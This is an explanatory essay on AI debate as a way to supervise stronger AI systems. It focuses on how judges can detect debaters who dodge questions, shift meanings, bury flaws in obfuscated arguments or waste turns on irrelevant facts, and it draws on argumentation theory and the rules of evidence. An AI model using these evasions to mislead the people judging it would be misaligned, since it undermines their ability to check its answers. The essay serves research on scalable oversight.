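# Checking that AI debaters' replies stay relevant to the question at issue

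## AI debate and why replies must bear on the question

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for rival answers to a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, reads the argument and picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) to address a limit of training on human approval, in which people rate a system's answers and the system learns to produce answers that people rate highly. That training works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. When the answer is a thousand-page proof, they mostly can't, and training then rewards whatever looks good to them.

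In AI debate, two debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and then a judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither has a reason to let the other's mistakes pass. In training, a model can play against a copy of itself, as Go programs have done. After training, the developers can skip the debate and use the model's opening answer, on the theory that a model that keeps losing with false answers will learn to open with true ones.

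AI debate depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question, but they give a reason to expect it. That reason depends on what the debaters are allowed to say to each other.

### Narrowing a dispute until the judge can check it

The debaters narrow their dispute so that the judge only has to rule on a small part of it. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about how many prime numbers lie below some huge number. In a smaller version, Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are actually six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The rules make her split her claim, so she says that four of them lie between 1 and 8 and three between 9 and 16. Her opponent Bob disputes the second figure, so she splits it into one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to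 16. Bob disputes the count for 13 to 16, and she says that one of those primes is 13 or 14 and the other is 15 or 16. Bob disputes the last pair, so Alice has to name the prime in it. She names 15 and loses because the judge notices that 15 is 3 times 5.

The judge added a few small numbers and checked one, without counting the primes. For a range of a million numbers, the same procedure takes about twenty halvings. It works because the parts of Alice's count must add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one part must be wrong, so Bob can always find the error in a smaller claim.

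Alice might also dodge the challenge. Bob says that there aren't three primes between 9 and 16, and instead of splitting that range, Alice replies that there are four between 1 and 8 and lists them. Her reply is true, it's about primes, and it even concerns her own earlier claim, but it doesn't break the false claim into smaller ones. Bob can repeat his challenge and Alice can repeat her evasion until they run out of turns, leaving the judge with the dispute they started with. The argument that errors get pushed down into checkable claims depends on Alice's reply being about the range Bob picked.

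In the mathematical version of debate, this wouldn't work for her. Irving and colleagues write a debate of two moves as ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y): on question q, Alice wins if she has a statement x that the judge H accepts whatever reply y Bob makes. They prove that with more moves, and with best play on both sides, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE even though the judge is only a fast algorithm. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. Bob's reply can be irrelevant, so H has to return the right verdict on irrelevant replies too, and the proof lets the designer choose H. For the prime debate, the designer can write a judge that rules against anyone whose move isn't a pair of numbers with the right sum, but nobody can program a human judge that way.

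Irving and colleagues (2018) illustrate debate in ordinary language with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement responds directly to the one before it. If Alice had instead said "Wait, no... Hawaii!", they think Bob should win, since Bali was enough to beat Alaska. In their account, a debater who switches arguments admits defeat, however good the new suggestion may be. This is in effect a relevance rule, and the judge has to apply it.

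A debater's silence is easier to interpret than an irrelevant reply. In another game from Irving and colleagues, two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see, and each may reveal a single pixel over the whole debate. If one debater says that a certain pixel is green and the other doesn't reveal a pixel to refute it, Irving and colleagues treat that as an admission that the claim is true. An irrelevant reply also leaves a claim unanswered, but a judge who doesn't notice this won't count it as a concession.

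The paper's one machine experiment gives some idea of how much it helps to hold a debater to a claim. Two search programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing its pixels to an image classifier, which acted as the judge. The classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. In six-pixel debates, the honest program won 88.9% of the time when the dishonest one had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% when it didn't. With four pixels, the corresponding figures were 48.2%, 85.2% and 59.7%. The dishonest program did a good deal better when it could adapt its claim, though some of the gap comes from the scoring, since without a commitment it won if the classifier chose any of the nine wrong digits. The programs also couldn't talk, so they couldn't dodge a question in words.

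### What a dodge costs when the judge's time is short

Evasion is sometimes merely annoying, because Bob can ignore Alice's digressions and prove his own case from start to finish. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a simplified debate in which the world is a long list of features and each turn truthfully reveals one of them. The judge updates correctly on each feature but hears only a fixed number of turns. If each debater has at least as many turns as the question has relevant features, the true answer wins, because either debater can reveal everything that matters without the other's help.

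With fewer turns, debate can go badly wrong. One of Kovařík and Carey's hard cases is a claim that holds only if every one of several conditions holds, where each condition has an even chance of holding beforehand. The honest debater has to reveal all of the conditions, while the opponent only has to avoid helping. Suppose the claim is true and has ten conditions, and each debater gets five turns. The honest debater shows that five conditions hold, and the opponent spends five turns on features that have nothing to do with the question. Five conditions remain unknown, so the judge puts the probability of the claim at (1/2)^5, or about 3%. The false answer wins easily, even though nobody lied and the judge's arithmetic was correct.

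Suppose the honest debater could ask which of the ten conditions fails, and the opponent had to name one. The judge, who can verify only one feature in this model, would check that condition and find that it holds, and the debate would end after two moves. Kovařík and Carey leave such moves out of their model, but they say that claims which commit a debater, and which the judge can later test, seem critical for debate to succeed.

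Evasion does harm when the full argument is too long for the judge to hear, which is also when people would want a debate.

### An ice cube with a bubble in it

In 2019 OpenAI researchers tested debate with people standing in for the AI systems, using physics puzzles that confuse most judges. In one puzzle, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the judge has to decide whether the water level will fall, stay the same or rise when the ice melts.

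It stays the same. Say the ice weighs 92 grams. Solid, it would fill about 100 cubic centimetres, and with a bubble of 20 cubic centimetres inside, the cube fills 120. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, a rule that the University of Illinois' *Floating Ice*, a physics question-and-answer page, credits to Archimedes. So the cube pushes aside 92 cubic centimetres of water with or without the bubble. The bubble just makes it ride higher, with 28 cubic centimetres above the surface instead of 8. When the ice melts it becomes 92 grams of water, which exactly fills the gap that the cube had made. The air drifts off into the room. (It weighs about two hundredths of a gram, too little to matter.)

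Suppose Alice has to defend "the level falls". Her case is tempting: the bubble was helping to push water aside, the air escapes when the ice melts, so the water closes in and the level drops. Bob sees the flaw and asks whether the floating cube pushes aside more than its own weight of water. If Alice says no, the meltwater fills the gap and her answer is dead. If she says yes, she contradicts Archimedes, and the judge can look that up or test it with a kitchen scale. Here are four things she might say:

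- "Yes. The bubble pushes aside extra water, on top of the cube's own weight."
- "Ice is less dense than water, which is why part of the cube sticks out."
- "What do you mean by 'pushes aside'? I can't answer until the question is clear."
- "The ice that matters is in Antarctica. It rests on land, so the sea does rise when it melts."

The reply about extra water is wrong, but it's the only one that moves the debate forward. If it were true, the level would fall, so it bears on the answer. It also puts Alice's mistake in a sentence short enough for the judge to check.

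The density reply is about floating ice, and it's true, so a fact-checker would pass it. But it would be just as true whether the water level rose, fell or stayed the same, so a judge learns nothing from it about which answer is right.

The request for a definition is harder to judge, because the question may actually be unclear. Irving and colleagues face a similar difficulty with debaters who say they don't know. They want judges to reward an admission of ignorance only when the debater successfully argues that the ignorance is justified, since otherwise a debater could claim ignorance about everything. The same condition would suit requests for clarification. Alice could name two meanings of "pushes aside" that lead to different answers, and then answer under each. If she can't, she's probably stalling.

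The Antarctica reply changes the subject, because Bob didn't ask about land ice. The University of Illinois page makes the reply's point about land ice as a warning against applying the ice-cube result to polar ice. The change of subject is easy to miss because the reply shares several words with the original puzzle.

### Replies that fail in other ways

We should distinguish between kinds of bad reply because the honest debater needs a different response to each. A false reply can be relevant, as the claim about extra water is. Bob wants Alice to say false things that the judge can check, so a rule that threw out false replies as irrelevant would throw out the statements that expose her.

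A debater can use an ambiguous reply to change her meaning when attacked. Suppose Alice says, "The bubble takes up room under the water." This might mean that part of the bubble lies below the surface, which may well be true but doesn't support her answer. Or it might mean that the bubble pushes aside extra water, which would support her answer but is false. When Bob attacks the second claim, Alice says she meant the first, and when he moves on, she goes back to using the second. Since only the second claim bears on her answer, Bob has to establish which one she means before anyone can judge whether her reply is relevant.

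Other replies are relevant but too complicated to check. Alice might produce a forty-page calculation involving heat flow, dissolved gas and surface tension which concludes that the level falls by a millimetre. This is relevant because a sound calculation of that kind would settle the question. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes the hardest version, the obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that would take more computation to find than either debater can manage. When Alice evades a question, Bob knows which one she skipped, but with an obfuscated argument he may be sure that something is wrong and have no idea where the flaw is, so making Alice answer his questions won't help him much.

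Challenges can be irrelevant too. In the 2018 design, a debater can win by exposing one flaw, even if the opponent made several other arguments. Irving and colleagues contrast this with competitive debating, which penalises people for leaving any argument unanswered. Their rule keeps debates short. But suppose Alice says that the cube weighs 92 grams when it weighs 91, and Bob points out the error. He is right, but the water level doesn't depend on the cube's exact weight. If the judge gives him the win, the debate ends without addressing the puzzle. So the judge has to check whether Bob's challenge, as well as Alice's reply, makes any difference to the answer.

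### Consultancy

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge may question it. Michael and colleagues introduced this comparison in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). The consultant must sometimes argue for the wrong answer, because otherwise the judge could just trust it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, meet this requirement by running the consultant separately on each of two rival statements. They treat consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary training on human feedback, where one system makes its case and a person decides whether to believe it.

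Without an opponent, only the judge can notice that the consultant evaded a question, and the judge knows the least about the subject. This seems to matter in practice, since *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the judges' errors in the 2023 consultancies with human consultants to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. A debate at least adds a second expert who can point out that Alice didn't answer.

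The expert still needs a turn to object when the other debater dodges the question. Carro and colleagues ran debates with Claude Opus 4.5 on both sides. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, and the two wrote at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds. A debater could therefore object to a dodge only in the next round, and could not reply to a dodge in the third.

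## What makes a reply relevant

A rule for debaters, or a program that checks their replies, needs a definition of relevance to catch dodges. Philosophers, argumentation theorists and lawyers have proposed definitions, and some of Alice's four replies count as relevant under one definition but not another.

### Grice's maxim of relation

In *Assessing relevance*, Macagno (2018) traces the modern idea of relevance to the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in 1975 that people in a conversation share a purpose and expect each other's remarks to serve it. Under Grice's maxim of relation, a contribution should be "appropriate to the immediate needs at each stage of the transaction." Grice gives the example of mixing a cake. He doesn't expect someone to hand him a good book, or even an oven cloth, although he may want the cloth later.

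Bob asked whether the floating cube pushes aside more than its own weight of water, so he needs a yes or a no. Alice's claim about extra water is false, but it satisfies the maxim because it answers his question. The Antarctica reply is irrelevant, like the good book. The density reply is closer to the oven cloth, since somebody may want that fact at some point but Bob doesn't need it now. Her request for a definition is appropriate if Bob's question is unclear.

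These verdicts seem right, but we reached them using our own sense of what Bob needed. Grice gave examples of appropriate remarks without defining relevance. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, whom Macagno quotes, complain that he left it "entirely undefined."

The maxim also assumes that speakers cooperate, and debaters don't. In one of Grice's examples, a driver says he is out of petrol and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The driver infers that the garage is probably open and sells petrol. A judge who interprets Alice's replies as generously will make her argument for her. On hearing that ice is less dense than water, the judge may suppose that this must somehow support a falling water level, because otherwise she wouldn't have mentioned it. Automatic graders based on Grice's maxims have the same problem. In a debate, the judge should make Alice state the connection.

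### Being about the same thing

In Sperber and Wilson's theory, a remark is more relevant the more it changes what the listener believes and the less effort it takes to understand. Walton and Macagno (2016), in *Profiles of Dialogue for Relevance*, argue that this measure doesn't work for arguments. In their example, a friend says that Brand X coffee tastes better than Brand Y, and someone objects that she is mistaken because the company behind Brand X also made a product responsible for the deaths of thousands of children. The objection may be a good reason not to buy the coffee, but it has no bearing on how the coffee tastes. It is still relevant under Sperber and Wilson's theory, because the listener learns something important from it. By the same theory, the Antarctica reply could be the most relevant of Alice's four, because the judge might find it the most informative.

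Walton and Macagno distinguish two senses of "relevant." One statement is topically relevant to another if they share a subject, and probatively relevant if it can be used in an argument for or against the other. "Bananas are yellow" and "Ontario imported over 20,000 bananas from Honduras in 2015" are both about bananas, but neither helps prove or disprove the other.

All four of Alice's replies are at least loosely topically relevant, because they all concern ice or the water it pushes aside. A checker that looked only for a shared subject would pass them all. It might catch a debater who starts talking about football, but a debater who wants to dodge a question has no reason to change the subject so obviously.

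### Looking for a chain of argument

Walton's account of probative relevance is that a statement is relevant to a claim if a chain of argument can lead from the statement to the claim, or to its denial. The chain can have many steps. Walton and Macagno turn this into a test that anyone can carry out with a pencil:

1. Identify the claim in dispute.
2. Draw the argument as the speaker gave it, with arrows from reasons to conclusions.
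3. Draw a second version that fills in the unstated steps needed to reach the disputed claim.
4. Compare the two, and see which steps were missing and whether anyone should accept them.

Software such as the Carneades Argumentation System can help with the third step. It searches for a path to the claim using common patterns of argument, the facts of the case and the statements the audience already accepts.

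For example, suppose a prosecutor in a bank robbery trial asks a witness whether she saw the defendant at the bank a week before the crime. The defence objects that this is irrelevant, and the judge asks how the testimony bears on the case. The prosecutor explains that the witness saw the defendant looking at the bank without going in, which suggests that he was studying it, which in turn suggests that he was planning the robbery. The judge allows the question. The defence is right that standing outside a bank hardly proves a plan to rob it, but a step in an argument can be relevant even if it is weak.

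A short argument connects Alice's claim about extra water to the question. If the cube pushes aside more than its own weight of water, the meltwater won't fill the gap, so the level falls. Connecting the Antarctica reply would require the false premise that ice floating in a glass behaves like ice resting on land. The request for a definition isn't a statement, so no argument can start from it.

The density reply is more surprising. Ice is less dense than water, so the cube floats, and Archimedes' rule about floating objects then implies that the level stays the same. A chain therefore connects Alice's reply to the main question, but it leads to Bob's answer. Her reply still passes Walton and Macagno's test, because they count arguments on either side. However, the judge learns nothing from it, since the puzzle already includes the fact that the cube is floating. The chain test thus allows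 replies that only repeat facts both sides accept.

Walton and Macagno say that a false premise can also make an argument irrelevant. Their example is a Canadian senator who defended his hometown, Windsor, after a novelist called it grimy. He mentioned its flower park, its fine schools and its hard-working people. A fine flower park is some reason to think that a city isn't grimy. But the remark about schools is irrelevant, because it would need a premise such as "cities with fine schools aren't grimy," which is false.

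This rule should not be applied to every false premise, because it would then make Alice's claim about extra water irrelevant. Her claim is false but would support her conclusion if it were true, whereas the senator's remark was true but did not support his. A relevance checker for debate should examine the link between a reply and the conclusion, and leave the truth of the reply to Bob and the judge.

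The harder problem is that a determined debater can nearly always find some chain of argument connecting a remark to the issue. Walton and Macagno describe a debate in the Canadian House of Commons about family allowances, in which one member attacked the government at length for allowing the sale of substandard tuna. The Speaker said he didn't know why they were debating tuna fish. The member replied that both issues affected the health and welfare of Canadians, and later said that the allowance cuts would hurt struggling families who were "often surviving on tuna." Walton and Macagno manage to draw a complete chain from the tuna to the bill, but it depends on that last claim, for which the member gave no evidence. The Speaker didn't pursue the matter and called on someone else. A fluent AI debater could almost always produce a similar connection, so a checker has to consider how good the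 chain is, because one that accepts any chain will accept almost any reply.

A checker can also make the opposite error and miss a chain that exists. Walton and Macagno point out that proving irrelevance can be much harder than suspecting it.

### Macagno's criteria and degrees of relevance

Macagno, in *Coding relevance* (2019), tries to make these judgements systematic enough for researchers to label transcripts. He worked with 36 hours of recorded lessons from a Portuguese school. His scheme begins with what a speaker is trying to do, such as persuade, share information, make a decision or clear up a misunderstanding. He then gives five criteria, which are rules of thumb that further evidence can overturn:

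1. If a reply is a different kind of move from the one it answers, that's a sign of irrelevance.
2. If it's a different kind of move and the topics are unrelated, it's usually irrelevant.
3. If it's the same kind of move but the topics are unrelated, it's usually irrelevant.
4. If it's the same kind of move and the topics are the same or related, it's usually relevant.
5. If we can't presume that it contributes to the point of what came before, it's irrelevant.

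A reply fails the fifth criterion, which matters most, if the speaker leaves the connection unstated and the listener either can't reconstruct it or has no reason to accept it once they have. A reply also fails if it adds nothing to what everyone has already granted. In one lesson, a pupil takes for granted that children can play during the break, and a classmate then says that they can. Macagno labels the classmate's remark irrelevant, although it's true and on topic.

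The density reply gives information on a related topic, so the fourth criterion creates a presumption that it's relevant. The fifth criterion overturns that presumption because the judge already knows that the cube floats. The Antarctica reply fails the third and fifth criteria. The claim about extra water passes. The request for a definition is a different kind of move from an answer, which raises suspicion under the first criterion. But Macagno says that this alone doesn't make a move irrelevant, so we still have to find out whether the request contributes anything.

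Macagno also has a middle grade, "weakly relevant," for replies whose missing premises we can reconstruct but can't presume the listener will accept. In his example, a chemistry teacher fails to light some magnesium with a candle, and a pupil asks why she doesn't use a light bulb. The teacher answers that she wouldn't have brought the candle if she hadn't tried it first. To turn this into a reason against the bulb, Macagno has to supply four unstated premises, including the doubtful one that a method that has worked before is more likely to work than an untried one. In his 2018 paper, he makes the strength of relevance depend on the number of steps, the kinds of argument involved and the premises left unstated. By that measure, the tuna speech is at best weakly relevant.

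These criteria look useful for debate, but Macagno illustrates them on selected excerpts and doesn't report how often two people using them would agree. A debater trained to win would also quickly learn to make the right kind of move on the right topic, so the judge would have to rely almost entirely on the fifth criterion. To apply it, the judge has to know which unstated premises are acceptable, and a judge who knew that about floating ice might not need the debate.

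### Local and global relevance

A reply can address the opponent's last question without helping to settle the debate, or vice versa. *Analyzing the pragmatic structure of dialogues* (Macagno and Bigi, 2017) describes conversations as networks of smaller goals that serve a larger one. People making a decision together, for instance, also have to gather information and persuade each other. So we can judge a remark's relevance to the immediate goal or to the overall one.

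In debate, a reply is locally relevant if it addresses its target, the claim or question it's supposed to answer. It's globally relevant if it helps to settle the main question. A reply from one of Macagno's pupils is globally relevant but not locally relevant. The class is proposing school rules, and the teacher asks a follow-up question about a proposed ban on mobile phones. The pupil answers, "Do not make chaos." This is a good school rule, but it doesn't answer the question about phones. Alice did the same thing in the prime-number debate when Bob challenged her count for 9 to 16 and she listed the primes up to 8. Her list was relevant to the total, but it didn't address the count Bob had challenged.

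In the reverse case, suppose Bob disputes the ice cube's exact weight, which doesn't affect the water level, and Alice replies that she weighed it twice. Her reply is locally relevant because it answers him directly, but it is globally irrelevant, and Bob is at fault for raising the point.

Bob should therefore pick targets that matter to the main question, and once he has, Alice should answer the target he picked.

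### The likelihood test

US federal courts use the definition of relevance in the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 401. Test for Relevant Evidence* (2011). Evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact more or less probable, and if that fact is of consequence in deciding the case. The committee that drafted the rule explained that relevance is a relation between a piece of evidence and something to be proved, not a property of the evidence itself. It defended the low threshold by quoting a legal textbook's remark that "a brick is not a wall", meaning that a single piece of evidence doesn't have to prove the case by itself.

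We can state the first half of the rule with probabilities. Call the statement E and the rival answers A and B. The likelihood of E under A is the probability that E would be true if A were the right answer. E is relevant if its likelihood under A differs from its likelihood under B. Bayes' theorem then gives the size of the change:

odds of A over B after E = odds before E × (likelihood of E under A ÷ likelihood of E under B)

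Suppose the judge thinks it equally likely that the water level falls and that it stays the same. Someone marked the level on the glass before the ice melted, and afterwards the water is slightly below the mark. If the level falls, the chance of seeing this is 0.8. If it stays the same, the chance is 0.4, because some water may have evaporated or the mark may have been careless. The first likelihood is twice the second, so the odds that the level falls rise from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.67. If both likelihoods had been 0.4, or both 0.8, the probability would have stayed at 0.5 and the observation would have been irrelevant.

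By this test, the density and Antarctica replies are irrelevant, because they would be true whichever debater was right about the glass. The claim about extra water is relevant, because it would be much more likely to be true if the level fell. The test doesn't apply to the request for a definition, because a question is neither true nor false.

We have to apply the test to the content of Alice's claim and ignore the fact that she made it. Alice has to defend "the level falls" whether or not it's true, so she would say that the bubble pushes aside extra water in either case, and her saying it is no evidence. Relevance concerns the difference the claim would make if it were true, so a judge who treats a relevant claim as established has made a mistake.

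A low threshold also has a drawback. A statement that moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.501 is relevant under the rule, so a debater could fill every turn with such statements. In court, Rule 403 allows a judge to exclude relevant evidence if the danger of wasting time, confusing the issues or causing unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. The drafting committee was fairly relaxed about background material, such as charts, that helps people understand the case without proving anything in dispute. A court might admit Alice's remark about density as background of this kind. In a debate where each side has three turns of 100 words, the judge has to be stricter.

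The likelihood test also shows that local relevance doesn't guarantee global relevance. When a die is rolled, learning that it shows 1 or 2 raises the chance that it shows 2 or 3 from a third to a half. Learning that it shows 2 or 3 raises the chance that it shows 3 or 4 by the same amount. Each statement supports the next, but the first rules out the last, because a die that shows 1 or 2 can't show 3 or 4. The prime-number debate avoids this problem because its steps are arithmetic. In a debate about history or medicine, the steps are only probable, so the judge should occasionally check whether a reply is relevant to the main question as well as to its target.

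### What people rate as helpful

In *Testing Bayesian measures of relevance in discourse* (2022), Warstadt and Agha tested whether measures of this kind match people's judgements. They wrote 150 short dialogues from ten yes-or-no questions, each with three background stories and five answers. In one set, a burglar asks an accomplice whether anyone is inside a house. The background might suggest that the family is on holiday or that they usually watch television at this hour. The answers range from "The whole family is inside the house" through "I heard voices coming from inside" and "There's a light on" to "The house has two entrances."

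One group of online participants estimated the probability of "yes" before hearing the answer, a second group estimated it afterwards, and a third rated how helpful the answer was. The researchers dropped 32 dialogues because the participants disagreed too much.

A traditional theory in linguistics, which counts a reply as relevant only if it rules out at least one possible answer, predicted participants' ratings poorly. If the question is whether anyone is home, a light in the window doesn't rule out an empty house, so on this theory it should seem as irrelevant as the number of entrances. But participants used the whole scale and rated strong clues as more helpful than weak ones.

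Two measures based on probability did only a little better:

- Entropy reduction is the fall in the judge's uncertainty. Entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over the possible answers, which comes to 1 bit for a 50–50 question and about 0.47 bits when the chances are 10% and 90%.
- KL divergence is the distance between the new probabilities and the old ones. It is the sum of p log(p/q) over the possible answers, where p is the new probability of an answer and q is the old one.

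Entropy reduction gives strange results when people change their minds. If a horse falls behind and its chance of winning drops from 80% to 20%, the uncertainty is unchanged, so the news scores zero. In the burglar's case, hearing voices moved the estimate from 12% to 60%. This increased the uncertainty, so the score was negative, although participants rated the answer's helpfulness at 0.96 out of 1.

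KL divergence handles both of those cases, but it scores answers too low when they confirm what people already suspected. In another dialogue, people thought there was a 71% chance that Adam had got the lead role in a play, and their estimate rose to 99% when they heard that he had. They gave this answer the maximum rating, but its KL score was only 0.65 out of 1. Over all the dialogues, helpfulness correlated at 0.37 with KL divergence and 0.34 with entropy reduction. Two cruder measures did better: the difference between the two estimates (0.54) and the final estimate alone (0.57).

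This is weaker evidence against the likelihood test than it might seem, because both failed measures depend on what people believed beforehand and the likelihood ratio doesn't. We can calculate the ratio from Warstadt and Agha's figures by dividing the odds after an answer by the odds before it. The ratio is about 40 for Adam's role, although rounding makes this rough, and 11 for the voices in the house. For a useless answer about fuzzy socks, in a dialogue about a different birthday present, it's 0.9, close to the 1 that marks an irrelevant statement. The helpfulness ratings for the three answers were 1, 0.96 and 0, respectively. Three examples don't establish much, and the four measures in the comparison didn't include this ratio, but it looks like a better candidate than the two that failed.

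It's also unclear how far these results apply to debate. The speakers in the dialogues had no reason to deceive anyone, so participants could take "the whole family is inside" at face value. And they rated helpfulness, which may not be quite the same as relevance.

### Two coins

Even a good measure can fail if we apply it to one statement at a time. Suppose we flip two fair coins, and the answer to the question is "yes" exactly when they land differently. Bob reveals that the first coin landed heads. The chance of this was one half whether the answer is "yes" or "no," so the statement is irrelevant. By the same reasoning, a statement about the second coin alone is irrelevant. But if Bob says that the first landed heads and the second tails, the answer is certainly "yes."

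If the question is whether ten coins show an even number of heads, a debater could reveal nine of them without changing the odds. Kovařík and Carey's hard case is easier in this respect, because each condition the honest debater reveals makes the claim more likely.

The ice puzzle is similar. Bob's best argument is that the cube weighs 92 grams and pushes aside 92 cubic centimetres of water. Neither number is relevant by itself, because whether the water level falls depends on whether the two match. A checker that scored Bob's statements one at a time might reject both, even though together they form a correct proof.

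Lawyers and argumentation theorists call a statement conditionally relevant if it matters only in combination with something else. The drafters of the Federal Rules of Evidence give the example of a spoken warning, which can't show that a person had notice of a danger unless they heard it.

We could score groups of statements instead, but ten statements form 1,023 possible groups. It would be simpler to have Bob announce what he's combining: "I'll give the cube's weight and then the amount of water it pushes aside, and you'll see that they match." Alice could abuse this by promising that the density of ice will become important later. The judge can deal with that by giving her credit only when she supplies the missing piece. The Canadian House of Commons has the same difficulty with its rule on relevance, according to Walton and Macagno, because the Speaker often can't tell whether a remark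 is relevant until the member has finished making it. If the Speaker interrupts too early, debate suffers, and if he waits too long, other members lose their chance to speak.

Scoring each statement on its own can also give too much credit. If Alice reports the mark on the glass three times in different words, each report appears to double the odds. The second and third add nothing, so the judge should score each statement by what it adds to everything the debaters have already said.

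### Replies that don't answer the question but may be proper

Some good replies don't give the questioner what they asked for. To judge whether these are relevant, we need to know who has to justify what. On Walton and Macagno's account, asking "Where is this going?" obliges the other side to sketch a chain of argument from their remark to the disputed claim, though it doesn't refute the remark. If they don't respond, we presume that the remark was irrelevant. This seems a sensible default for debate, since the debater who made the remark knows better than anyone why she made it.

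**Rejecting a false presupposition.** Alice might ask Bob, "When the ice melts, what fills the extra space that the bubble was taking up in the water?" Any direct answer would concede that there was extra space. Bob should be able to reply that there wasn't, because the cube pushes aside 92 cubic centimetres with or without the bubble. Walton and Macagno don't discuss this case directly, but they describe an ancient theory of rhetoric that supports counting his reply as relevant. A defendant accused of theft can deny taking the property, say that it was his own, or admit taking it but argue that he was disarming a lunatic. Each reply is relevant because it disputes something the charge depends on.

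To reject a presupposition, Bob has to name it and give a reason to doubt it that the judge can check. Alice then has to defend it, because it's her claim. Bob shouldn't be able to avoid a question by rejecting a detail that doesn't affect the answer. If Alice asks what happens when "the 91-gram cube" melts, he can correct the weight, but he still has to answer.

**Asking for clarification.** The likelihood test can't score a question, but we can check whether the answer to it would change anything. If Alice asks, "What do you mean by 'pushes aside'?", she might point out that the phrase could refer to the whole space the cube takes up, which is 120 cubic centimetres, or only to the part below the surface, which is 92. Her request is legitimate because these readings give different answers to Bob's question, and it's her job to show that they do. On the first reading, she can say yes, but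 this doesn't help her because the part of the cube above the surface isn't holding back any water. On the second, the answer is no, and she loses. If she can produce two readings with different answers, Bob has to choose one, and he shouldn't be able to use the ambiguity against her later. Otherwise, he doesn't have to explain, and his original question stands.

**Attacking the opponent's credibility.** Whether this is relevant depends on how much the judge is relying on the opponent's word. In the example where the water ended up slightly below the mark, suppose the judge has only Alice's report of this, and the report raised the probability of a falling level from 0.5 to 0.67. Bob then shows that Alice misreported two other measurements in the same debate. If the judge concludes that she would have reported a drop whatever happened, her report is equally likely whether or not the level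 is falling, and the probability returns to 0.5. Bob's attack isn't about the water and wouldn't move the odds on its own, but it cancels the effect of Alice's earlier report, as in the coin example.

If Alice appeals to Archimedes' principle instead, her record doesn't matter, because the judge can look up the principle. The objection to the coffee drinker fails for a related reason. Walton and Macagno can connect it to taste only by supposing that someone who ignores a company's misdeeds can't be trusted about the company, and therefore can't be trusted about flavour, and both steps are doubtful.

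Courts may exclude an attack on someone's character even when it's slightly relevant, because it could prejudice the jury. A debate judge should be cautious for the same reason, since it's much easier to dislike Alice than to understand buoyancy. So if Bob attacks Alice's character, he should have to identify the claim that rests on her word and give an example of her unreliability that the judge can verify.

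## Testing relevance by which claim a reply attacks

A checker could avoid much of the guesswork about unstated premises by looking only at which earlier statement each reply attacks. That is enough to work out whether a new reply affects the opening claim, without knowing what any of the statements mean. *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005) develops this idea in detail, using games between a proponent who defends a claim and an opponent who challenges it.

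### Attack or surrender

Every move after the opening has to name one earlier move by the other player as its target, and it must either attack that target or surrender to it. The target needn't be the latest move. What a player can do depends on the kind of move the target is:

| Target | Ways to attack it | Ways to surrender to it |
|---|---|---|
| A claim | Ask why | Concede the claim |
| A "why" question | Give an argument for the claim | Retract the claim |
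| An argument | Ask why about a premise, or give an argument that defeats it | Concede a premise or the conclusion |

One argument can defeat another by supporting the opposite conclusion, by denying a premise, or by showing that the premises don't support the conclusion. A player may reply to the same target more than once, but can't repeat a reply to it or take back a surrender.

Under these rules, Alice's list of the primes up to 8 isn't a legal reply to Bob's question about the range from 9 to 16. She has to argue that there are three primes in that range or retract the claim.

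### Labelling each move "in" or "out"

Prakken tracks who is winning by labelling each move "in" or "out". A move is in if the other player has surrendered to it, if nobody has attacked it, or if every attack on it is out. Otherwise it's out. The proponent is winning while the opening move is in, and otherwise the opponent is.

An unanswered question therefore counts against the player who should have answered it. Until Alice answers Bob's question about the primes, the question stays in and her claim stays out, even if she tells the judge many other true things.

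In a longer example using the ice cube, Bob is the proponent, so his moves begin with P, and Alice is the opponent, so hers begin with O. In P1, Bob claims that the water level stays the same because the meltwater exactly fills the gap that the cube made. In O2, Alice attacks P1 by claiming that the level falls because the bubble pushes aside extra water that the meltwater won't replace. In P3, Bob attacks O2 by arguing that there is no extra water, since a floating object pushes aside exactly its own weight in water. In O4, Alice attacks P3 by arguing that this rule holds only for solid objects, and this cube is hollow. In P5, Bob attacks O4 by pointing out that steel ships are hollow too, and the rule holds for them.

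We compute the labels from the end of the chain:

- P5 is in, because nobody has attacked it.
- O4 is out, because P5 attacks it and P5 is in.
- P3 is in, because its only attacker, O4, is out.
- O2 is out, because P3 is in.
- P1 is in, because its only attacker, O2, is out.

Bob is therefore winning.

### Which replies change the result

Prakken defines an attack as relevant if it changes the label of the opening move. A surrender is relevant if an attack on the same target would have been. Prakken's later overview, *Models of Persuasion Dialogue*, covers both cases with one condition. A move is relevant if labelling its target "out" would make the speaker the current winner.

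After P5, the possible attacks come out as follows:

| Next move | Effect on the labels | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| Alice attacks P5 | P5 out, O4 in, P3 out, O2 in, P1 out | Yes |
| Alice attacks P3 | P3 out, O2 in, P1 out | Yes |
| Alice attacks P1 | P1 out | Yes |
| Bob attacks O4 again | O4 was already out, so P1 stays in | No |
| Bob attacks O2 again | O2 was already out, so P1 stays in | No |

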